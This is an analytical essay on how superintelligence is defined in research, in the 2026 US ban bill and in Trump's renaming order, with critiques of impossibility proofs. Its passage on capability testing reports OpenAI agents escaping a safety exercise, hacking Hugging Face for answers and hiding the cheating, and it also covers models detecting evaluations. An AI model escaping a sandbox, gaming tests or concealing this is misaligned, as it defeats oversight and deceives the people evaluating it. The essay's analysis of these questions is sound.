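They also suggest thinking of AGI as a floor, a level of ability that a system reaches in every area, with spikes above it in some. The same idea works for superintelligence if the floor is above the best human performance. In the table, the first machine's score of 35 on images would then disqualify it, however good it was at mathematics. This approach still requires a list of abilities, but nobody has to weight them.

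### Are people general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, raise a different objection to the standard in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that human intelligence is itself specialised, because evolution made people good at what helped them survive, and that it feels general only because people can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, yet he plays badly compared with ordinary chess software. In their view, humans are bad at chess, and Carlsen is good at it only by human standards.

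Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if this is true, real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

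They seem to be right about people, but this does little to weaken Genewein and colleagues' definition. That definition covers the things people do, and if people are narrow specialists, beating them at their specialities is a more limited task than mastering every possible problem.

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no single learning method is best for every problem. They conclude that a system built both to predict how proteins fold and to fold laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either. This is a sensible engineering argument for using specialists, but DeepMind's definition allows an ASI to be a collective, so a large group of specialised machines that passed work to one another could qualify.

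Goldfeder and colleagues propose their own goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which is a system that can learn to surpass people at any task people can do, as well as at useful tasks people can't do. They would measure such a system by how quickly it learns. Given time to learn, it would come close to meeting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, so the dispute is largely about the word "general" and how to do AI research. The goal also brings back the problem of weights, because they don't specify which tasks count as useful.

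### Vague boundaries and clear cases

None of these arguments gives "virtually all tasks" an exact boundary, but many useful words lack one. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man has to lose before he is bald, yet many men clearly are bald and many aren't. Similarly, AlphaFold is clearly not an ASI, while a system that outdid the best human organisations in every science, profession and art clearly would be.

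Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum, so they need a large gap between AGI and ASI but no exact threshold for either. That is enough for studying how AGI might develop into ASI. A definition without exact thresholds would be much less helpful to someone who had to classify a borderline system, such as one that outperformed whole research fields at science but couldn't run a school.

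### Advantages and limits of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we consider groups of AI systems. Their main reason is that an AI is a program, which people can copy and run on any sufficiently powerful computer. They list six advantages over biological minds, all of which grow with computing power:

- **Input and output:** current language models can take in several books in seconds.
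- **Thinking speed:** more computing power lets an AI think faster or follow more lines of thought at once.
- **Memory:** an AI can keep far more in mind than a person and can memorise large parts of the internet.
- **Change of hardware:** an AI can move to a faster or more efficient computer.
- **Exact copying:** people can duplicate an AI along with everything it has learned, and can pause it or restore it from a backup.
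- **Shared experience:** one copy can pass on what it has learned to the others, in some cases by sending them the raw changes that learning made to it.

These advantages match the clauses of the definition quite closely. Copying could supply the tens of thousands of workers, shared experience would help coordinate them, and faster thinking could meet the speed requirement. A country that wants 20,000 more human surgeons has to train each of them for years. With digital surgeons, it would only have to train one and then pay for the computers and robots for the copies.

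These advantages have limits. Running more copies of a system doesn't make any one of them more intelligent, and identical copies are likely to share the same blind spots. An agent may not be able to learn how to act well from a record of another agent's actions alone. Genewein and colleagues also discuss Neil Lawrence's argument that slow communication partly benefits people, because it forces them to form deep models of the world and compress what they know into abstractions. Machines that exchange data quickly may not need to do this and so may never learn to. Training on human writing seems to give them some of our abstractions, but it is unclear whether these are enough.

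Even a system far above the threshold would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. It couldn't send a signal faster than light, and its computations would use energy. Imperfect measurements would limit its forecasts. Some problems might require more computation than any machine could perform, although approximate answers are often good enough. Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop would also apply to an ASI. It is hard to tell from these limits whether an ASI could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

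The definition's requirement to be ten times faster is also hard to apply to work that depends on physical processes. A study that follows patients for ten years can't be finished in one, whoever runs it, unless a simulation can replace the patients. Either such studies are among the exceptions that "virtually all" permits, or the requirement applies only to the thinking.

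## Two legal definitions: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the Super Intelligence order

A vague definition of superintelligence can cause much more trouble in a law than in a research paper. In September 2026, American politicians produced two texts that define the term very differently. One is a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence and imprison people who build it. The other is a presidential order that uses the name "Super Intelligence" for all AI, including software such as spam filters.

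### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the bill on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of artificial superintelligence, and the ban would cover a system that met either. The first covers systems whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

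The words "match or exceed" set a much lower threshold than Bostrom's definition or Google DeepMind's. A system that only matches people is usually called an AGI, and "a broad range" of tasks is fewer than "virtually all". The summary also doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an ordinary adult or with the best specialist in each field. Press descriptions of the bill suggest a higher threshold. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office about systems that "surpass human intelligence", and an Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), also describes the banned systems as exceeding human ability. A company whose system roughly matched human ability would need to know which threshold the law used.

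An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, used a narrower description. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, it concerned systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. A chatbot that answered every question brilliantly but did nothing on its own would probably not fit that description, though it could meet the first part of Sanders and Casar's.

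The second part of their definition is about danger, so it could apply to an AI that surpassed people in only a few strategic fields. But it would be hard to enforce, because nobody can safely test whether a system can disempower humanity. The word "undermining" is also somewhat unclear. A program that only wrote convincing lies about elections might undermine a government, but a court would probably not treat that as disempowering humanity.

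The bill would also create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence that could supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies would have to pause advanced AI development until the department had rules in place. After that, they would have to submit plans before developing such systems and get approval before releasing them to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the forced dissolution of a firm.

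Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The Republican-controlled Congress did not pass the bill, and unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January. Sanders demanded a ban again in a Senate speech on 1 December (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that he will try again in January with a Senate majority behind him. Even if both chambers passed the bill, President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, could veto it.

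### The Super Intelligence order

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, on 29 September. It directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

The order takes its definition from an existing federal statute on AI. The statute covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*). That includes software that recommends films. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a client alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the order changes what the government calls these technologies but not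 which technologies federal law covers.

Trump told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". The order gives the more serious reason that today's most advanced systems do far more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. This might justify a new name for those systems, but not applying it to simpler software such as spam filters.

The borrowed definition may be temporary. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the statute. The deadline was 28 November. No proposed definition seems to have become public by early December, though Kratsios may have sent the president a draft privately. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes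 confusion among federal agencies*, still gave the borrowed definition on 6 December.

The day after Trump signed the order, Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed an order for state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. This keeps state documents consistent with the laws and standards they refer to. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress wouldn't adopt the new name either. He would use "SI" only for the most advanced language models, those at or near what he called "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu's distinction is useful, but somebody would still have to decide where the high bar is and what counts as close to it.

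Federal agencies use both names. Giella found a State Department page that describes a programme as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The confusion could spread to business. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Orwellian Effort To Force A ‘Mandatory’ AI Rebrand* (2026) reports that Trump announced the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what public companies tell investors, will soon make the term mandatory. A firm that sells invoice-sorting software could then truthfully tell investors that it sells Super Intelligence, which would mislead some of them.

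### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The campaign for a ban began before the bill. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably.

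The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "Cognitive" excludes physical work, whereas Google DeepMind's definition leaves it unclear whether physical work counts. "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together. A machine that was better than any individual scientist but worse than a large laboratory would qualify only on the first reading.

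Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that nobody could turn a statement this vague into policy. That would be a fair criticism of a draft law, but the statement wasn't a draft law. People can agree that something should be illegal before lawyers have worked out the wording, as they did with chemical weapons.

A deeper problem is that the statement describes a finished system, whereas the signatories want to stop companies from developing one. Inspectors would be too late if they waited until a machine had outperformed everyone at essentially everything. A workable ban therefore has to prohibit something earlier that officials can recognise, and the statement doesn't specify what.

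### Three systems under five definitions

The table applies the definitions to a chess engine, a current frontier model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and an imaginary system that far outperforms all of humanity, working together, at every cognitive task.

| Definition | Chess engine | Current frontier model | System that outperforms humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | No | No | Yes |
| Google DeepMind (2026) | No | No | Yes, if it is also fast enough |
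| *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) | No | No | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar's bill (2026) | No | Arguably | Yes |
| Trump's order (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the order's definition covers the chess engine. The engine makes decisions that affect a virtual environment, the board, in pursuit of an objective that people gave it, and the statute requires little more than that. The engine beats every human player, but the other definitions exclude it because they require breadth and it can only play chess.

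The definitions differ most seriously over the frontier model. It is not superintelligent under the definitions from Bostrom, Google DeepMind and the 2025 statement, because it is still worse than people at some ordinary tasks and worse than good specialists at others. It counts under the order for the same reason the chess engine does. Whether it counts under the bill depends on words that the sponsors' summary leaves open. The model matches or beats an ordinary adult at mathematics, programming, translation and law, which most people would consider a broad range of tasks, so it could count by that comparison, but not if it must match leading specialists in every field.

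The rest of the bill suggests that Sanders and Casar don't mean to include current models. They propose a permanent ban on superintelligence and a separate, temporary pause on advanced AI. If today's best models already counted as superintelligent, the permanent ban would cover them and the pause would be nearly redundant. Courts generally avoid interpretations that make part of a law pointless, so a judge might well set the threshold above current models. But a company's lawyers couldn't be sure of that, and a model released a year later might exceed the threshold.

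The definitions give the same result for the imaginary system, except that Google DeepMind's also requires speed. A slow but brilliant machine could fail that requirement and still be extremely dangerous. The definitions give different results for a slightly weaker machine, one that is much better than any individual at everything but cannot match a large, well-run organisation. The first superintelligence may well be like this. Such a machine satisfies Bostrom's definition and the bill's but fails Google DeepMind's, and whether it meets the statement's depends on what "all humans" means.

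### What regulators could measure instead

Since nobody can measure superintelligence directly, regulators could measure something that tends to accompany it. The most popular candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A company can estimate this number before training starts, so the law can apply before the system exists. Large training runs also require thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find than ideas or files.

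The European Union's AI Act uses compute this way, as a first filter. It imposes extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The company can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, proposes much stricter limits. Its researchers published a draft international agreement in 2025 that would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and require supervision of training between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone who owns advanced chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in facilities that inspectors monitor.

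The two limits work together. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at best, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the main limit of 10^24 operations, so a small group with unregistered chips couldn't break it quickly. The group could, however, reach the lower limit of 10^22 in less than three weeks.

A limit of 10^24 operations prohibits many systems that aren't superintelligent. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, 20 times the limit. A large model that only predicted the weather could also exceed it, although the draft allows exemptions for fields such as medical technology and self-driving cars. MIRI's researchers accept such a broad ban because they don't know how much compute a superintelligence would need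 and want a wide safety margin.

Compute limits can also become too loose, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 64 in four years, from 10^26 operations to about 1.6 × 10^24, and would drop below 10^24 some months later. To prevent this, the MIRI draft would allow the limits to be lowered and would restrict research into more efficient methods. Governments would find research much harder to police than chips, and many scientists would object.

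Training compute also doesn't measure how a model is used after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it has more time to think, and a million copies can do work that one cannot. Two companies could train equally large models and get very different results by using them differently.

The alternative is to test for dangerous capabilities. Sanders and Casar's bill includes a version of this by banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reports that these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Such tests measure what people fear more directly than compute does, and they could catch a small, specialised model that could only design viruses.

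The list may be too broad, though, because existing systems can already deceive people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating. A literal ban on systems capable of deception would probably cover those agents and many ordinary chatbots. The department could avoid this by setting a minimum level of deception, but it would then have to define that level too.

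Tests can also miss capabilities. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its reasoning, so an inspector with the wrong harness would have badly underestimated it. A model may also behave differently if it detects a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Testing also comes after at least some of the training, when a dangerous system may already exist, and the Hugging Face attack happened during an exercise that was supposed to be safe.

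Compute limits and capability tests fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use both. A compute limit could determine which projects need permission and inspection, and tests could determine what their developers may do next. A company with an unusually efficient method might still stay under the compute limit.

### Whether the law needs a precise definition

Many laws work despite using imprecise words. Drivers must take "reasonable" care, and American competition law makes some "unreasonable" restraints of trade a crime. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition law was too vague for criminal cases. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that people's fates often depend on correctly judging a matter of degree. On this view, critics of the bill and the 2025 statement demand more precision than they expect of other laws.

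This has a limit, because the US Constitution requires a criminal law to give people fair warning of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed "a serious potential risk" of injury. The main problem was how judges had to apply the phrase, not the phrase itself. They had to estimate the risk in an imagined typical version of the crime, instead of looking at what the person had done, and then decide how much risk was too much.

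Google DeepMind's definition would be risky in a criminal law for a similar reason. A jury would have to imagine how tens of thousands of experts from 2010 would have performed. The first part of the bill's definition is safer because it concerns what an actual system can do, which a court can hear evidence about. The bill would still have to specify a comparison group and a list of tasks before the phrase "match or exceed human cognitive performance" could fairly support a 20-year sentence.

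"Reasonable care" also works because courts have applied it to many thousands of accidents, and each decision makes the next one easier to predict. Courts have no such cases about superintelligence, and if its critics are right about the danger, society might not get the chance to learn from a few mistakes.

The bill's licensing system partly solves this problem. A company would submit its plans and learn the department's view before building anything, so it wouldn't have to guess what a jury might think years later. Officials could publish compute limits and test scores, revise them as the technology changed, and use the broad definition only for cases these didn't cover. Companies would have less freedom and depend heavily on the department's judgement. Supporters of a ban would consider these minor drawbacks, but people who think superintelligence is impossible or far away would not.

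## A claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

A ban on superintelligence would be pointless if nobody could ever build it. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gives two arguments that human-level machines are possible. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. He defines a superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, complained in an article for the IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, that Chalmers refused to define these terms. The published paper does define them, though nobody knows how to measure the gap in intelligence between a human and a mouse.

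### Arguments from the brain and from evolution

Chalmers's emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine, which means simulating its workings closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour.
3. Such an emulation would be an AI.

It follows that there will be human-level AI unless a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate effort stops it. Chalmers allows centuries for this.

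Some critics deny that a computer could imitate a brain. Roger Penrose, for example, thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can carry out. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build an artificial system that used the same processes, since his argument doesn't require an ordinary computer. John Searle objects that even a perfect imitation might have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by judging intelligence only by behaviour, as Bostrom does in his definition. Others believe that something non-physical helps to control the brain. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter settled.

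The weakest premise is that people will be able to emulate a brain. Chalmers supports it by arguing that a simulation can reproduce physical processes as closely as we like. That may be true, but the simulation could still need far too much computing power to run. Somebody would also have to measure the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons and the connections between them. Chalmers points to steady progress in understanding and simulating biological systems, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone will eventually emulate a brain.

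His shorter argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without any foresight, so people should be able to do it much faster by using their intelligence. The step from evolution to people is weak because evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck. Its success on Earth tells us little about the odds, since nobody would exist to ask about them on a planet where it failed.

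Neither argument shows on its own that AI will exceed the human level. A better emulation of a brain is a more accurate copy, but it isn't any more intelligent. Chalmers therefore adds that AI will probably come from an "extendible" method, or soon lead to one, meaning a method that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He notes that human reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce genius babies. Machine learning probably is, because engineers can improve the algorithm or train it for longer. The idea of an intelligence explosion depends on a separate premise, that the resulting systems would go on to design much better ones.

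### The learning problem

Machine learning is also the method today's AI companies rely on, so a proof that it can't reach the human level would be important. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a human-like program could exist, but they argue that nobody could find it in a realistic time.

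The proof involves an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour. Each item pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet, to find a program that fits into a fixed amount of computer memory and responds to situations as a person might.

The standard for success is deliberately very low. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show 20 of them in a given situation. A program that chose at random would pick a human-like behaviour 2% of the time. Ingenia's program only has to beat this by a small margin. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but not too fast. If n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation, a margin of 1/n² is acceptable, so with n = 100 a success rate of 2.01% would be enough. The learning method doesn't have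 to produce such a program every time, as long as its chance of doing so isn't negligible.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is intractable, meaning the work grows too fast to be feasible as the problem gets bigger. The table compares a method that needs n² steps for a problem of size n with one that needs 2^n, on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

| n | Steps if the work grows as n² | Steps if it grows as 2^n | Time for 2^n steps |
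|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | about 1,000 | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 10^15 | 13 days |
| 60 | 3,600 | about 10^18 | 37 years |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 10^30 | 40 trillion years |

Faster computers hardly help with the second method, because a machine a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more bits in the same time.

### The proof, step by step

The proof uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can collect examples, each a string of bits with an answer, 0 or 1. One of two things is guaranteed to be true, and the solver must find out which: either some fast program below a certain length predicts every answer correctly, or no program below that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

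The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the puzzle is NP-hard, although it sounds easy because the two cases are so different. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would also give efficient methods for thousands of other problems, including many in scheduling and logistics, that no one has been able to solve efficiently. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

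Now suppose that somebody has an efficient method, M, for learning human-like behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues show how to use it to solve the puzzle:

1. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle and treat its strings as situations and its answers as behaviours.
2. Give M examples from the puzzle and let it produce a program.
3. Test the program on new examples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program that does best.
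5. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If no program of the permitted length can beat a coin toss, M can't produce one that does, so the answer will be right. If a perfect program exists, M has a reasonable chance of finding a program that beats a coin toss, and running M repeatedly makes success very likely. For example, if M works only one time in 50, the chance that 500 attempts all fail is about 1 in 24,000. M would therefore solve an NP-hard problem efficiently, so M can't exist if that is impossible.

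Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look human-like but is "wrong in exponentially many situations". They apply this conclusion to language, reasoning and perception as well as to the mind as a whole, because people can use each of these abilities in an unlimited range of situations.

### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out a problem in the first step. M was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the puzzle's answers don't come from people and can follow any pattern for which a computer can quickly generate examples. A method might learn human behaviour very well and still fail on many of these patterns.

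Children learn whatever language the people around them speak, but no child learns to break modern ciphers by looking at encrypted messages. Human languages have a structure that suits the way children learn, while good ciphers are designed to have no structure that anyone can use. Children's inability to break ciphers therefore doesn't show that they can't learn languages.

The proof works if M has to learn every pattern of this kind, and the paper's appendix requires M to succeed on any distribution of data. But then the theorem shows only that no efficient method can learn everything that some short program could predict. Computer scientists have known this in general terms since the 1980s, and it isn't specific to people.

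Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks that machines can already learn. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the right labels for photographs" doesn't change the mathematics, so the proof would also imply that machines can't learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A neural network learned to do this well in 2012. The proof would even imply that it is intractable to learn to sort pictures by whether they are brighter or darker than a fixed level, which is trivially easy.

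Labelling a fixed set of photographs is a narrow task, unlike human vision in general, as Van Rooij and colleagues could point out, but their proof doesn't use this difference. It requires only that a computer can generate examples of the data efficiently.

They consider that requirement fairly important, and van Rooij has defended it on social media. It does limit the data the proof covers, but Guerzhoy replies that it still allows a lot of data that no human would produce. Encrypted messages meet the requirement, for example, because a computer can encrypt a message in an instant.

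The mistake also undermines the claim that real engineers face an even harder task than Ingenia does. Real engineers have messier data, but they only have to learn how people behave, while Ingenia has to be ready for any pattern. So we can't tell whose task is harder.

### Can the proof be repaired?

To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically, which nobody has done, and show that this particular behaviour is hard to learn. They would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. The network that succeeded on ImageNet, for example, had a design suited to natural images. Even if a general search through all possible programs is hopeless, a method with the right bias for human behaviour might work well.

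Another way to repair the proof would be to find human behaviour that nobody could learn to predict. For instance, people can encrypt messages by hand, and no machine could predict the result without the secret key. Guerzhoy considers this case uninteresting. It also seems irrelevant to human-likeness, since another person couldn't predict the message either, and a machine can behave like a person without predicting exactly what a particular person will do.

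Van Rooij and Guest, in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), restate the theorem without discussing Guerzhoy's objection. They write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. Guerzhoy's paper has appeared in the same journal as the original proof.

Guerzhoy's argument is much stronger than van Rooij and colleagues'. The theorem may well be correct as a statement about learning in general, but it doesn't show that human-like behaviour is intractable to learn. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that it is tractable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. They are right to object when companies talk as if it were.

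Existing systems also make their conclusion hard to accept. Van Rooij and colleagues say that today's AIs fail to meet even Ingenia's low standard. But a language model chooses each piece of text from tens of thousands of word fragments, and it nearly always chooses one that a person might have written. A random choice would almost never do so. No finite set of tests can refute a theorem about situations of unlimited length, but these systems handle text much better than "slightly better than chance" suggests.

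Guerzhoy (2026) connects the dispute to evolution in a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. He argues that if producing beings with human-level language is intractable, then either the usual belief about NP-hard problems is wrong or an extraordinarily unlikely event happened on Earth. He thinks the first is easier to believe. This goes too far, because intractability describes how fast the work grows as problems grow without limit, and human evolution is a single case. Evolution could solve one case without an efficient method for all of them. Still, evolution produced human intelligence with finite resources, so anyone who says the task would take longer than the sun will last has to explain why engineers would do so much worse.

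### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith argue, without relying on complexity theory, that no computer will match human intelligence. They describe the mind and brain as a complex system, even more complex than the weather or an economy. Such a system keeps changing how its parts interact, and its behaviour depends on its history and surroundings, so its past behaviour is not a representative sample of its future behaviour. Computers can only run mathematical models, they say, and no model can capture a system like this accurately enough.

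Conversation is one of their main examples. Each remark can change the meaning of what comes next, so no collection of past conversations covers every situation a speaker might face.

Even if Rapaport is wrong and the impossibility is more than practical, modelling a mind is different from matching what it can do. The engineers who built Deep Blue didn't need a model of Kasparov's brain to beat him at chess. Evolution produced human minds without a model of them. People talk to each other without a mathematical model of the mind and without being able to predict each other's next sentence.

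Landgrebe and Smith also expected that machines would never master human language. Current language models make mistakes, but they can discuss almost any subject at length, much better than the argument implies they could. The argument is stronger against copying a particular person's mind exactly, because small errors in the copy might grow, as they do in weather forecasts.

### Kelly on trade-offs

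Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, accepts that machines will surpass people at many things but denies that any could surpass them at everything. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it has hidden thousands of nuts, which few people could do. He adds that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that is good at everything will be worse at each task than a specialist.

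Kelly's point about dimensions is much the same as Chilson and Schwitzgebel's, and it likewise doesn't apply to a machine that is ahead of people on every dimension. Chalmers also restates his argument without assuming a single scale of intelligence. He needs only some specific ability, such as programming, that helps systems build other systems that are better at it, and that tends to accompany other abilities people care about.

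The trade-offs are real, but they apply to designs with the same resources. A smartphone takes worse pictures than a good modern camera, yet it is a better camera, calculator and clock than almost anything on sale in 1900. Similarly, a general machine might lose to specialised machines at every task and still beat people at all of them. To rule this out, Kelly would have to show that human brains are already close to the physical limit on at least one important dimension. That seems unlikely, because the brain runs on about 20 watts and the birth canal limits its size at birth.

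### What would rule out superintelligence

Even a sound proof that machines can't learn to be human-like wouldn't rule out superintelligence. In Ingenia's problem, a response counts as a success only if a person might have given it, so a brilliant chess move that no human would find counts as a failure. AlphaZero found such moves after learning chess by playing against itself, without records of human games.

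A proof that superintelligence is impossible would have to specify exactly which tasks machines can't do better than people. It would also have to cover every way of building a machine, including brain emulation and artificial evolution, and apply to problems of realistic size. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, objects that complexity theory mostly describes how deterministic, fully general methods behave as problems grow without bound. The objection is only partly fair to van Rooij and colleagues, whose theorem also covers methods that use chance and are only roughly right, but the gap between theory and practice is real. Finding the shortest route through a large number of cities is NP-hard, yet software routinely finds much better routes than people do without solving every case perfectly.

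The hardest part of such a proof would be explaining why the obstacle stops machines but not brains. If a task is intractable for every physical system, people can't do it either, so a machine can surpass them without doing it. If people can do the task, at least one kind of physical system can, and the proof would have to identify something in the brain that engineers could never copy or replace. The quantum processes Penrose proposed would qualify only if nobody could build a device that used them.

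## AI in mathematics and forecasting: two tests of superhuman performance

Mathematics and forecasting are good fields for comparing AI systems with people, because a proof is either valid or not, and anyone can check a forecast once the event has happened. In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. They have matched the best human forecasters but have not clearly surpassed them.

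### Matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying matrices is one of the most common jobs computers do. Each entry in the answer combines a row of the first grid with a column of the second. If the grids have n rows and n columns, the answer has n² entries and each takes n multiplications, so the obvious method takes n³ multiplications. Doubling n multiplies the work by eight.

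In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two grids of numbers with seven multiplications instead of eight. The method also works on bigger grids, because a programmer can cut one into four blocks and treat it as a two-by-two grid whose entries are smaller grids. The saving then repeats at every level. Doubling a grid's width n makes the work only about seven times as large, so the work grows as about n^2.81.

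Mathematicians then spent decades trying to find the lowest possible exponent. It can't be below 2, since the resulting grid has n² entries to write down, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. OpenAI's answer is 9/4, or 2.25. The table gives the approximate number of operations for grids with a million rows, ignoring constant factors.

| Method or limit | Exponent | Operations |
|---|---|---|
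| Obvious method | 3 | 10^18 |
| Strassen (1969) | 2.81 | 7 × 10^16 |
| Best method by 2024 | 2.371 | 1.7 × 10^14 |
| True limit, proved in 2026 | 2.25 | 3 × 10^13 |
| What many researchers expected | 2 | 10^12 |

In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) explains the two halves of the result for general readers. Proving one half, that the exponent is at most 9/4, only requires finding a method that fast, and OpenAI published one in early October. Human researchers soon found their own proofs of this half, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, wrote out one version for other specialists.

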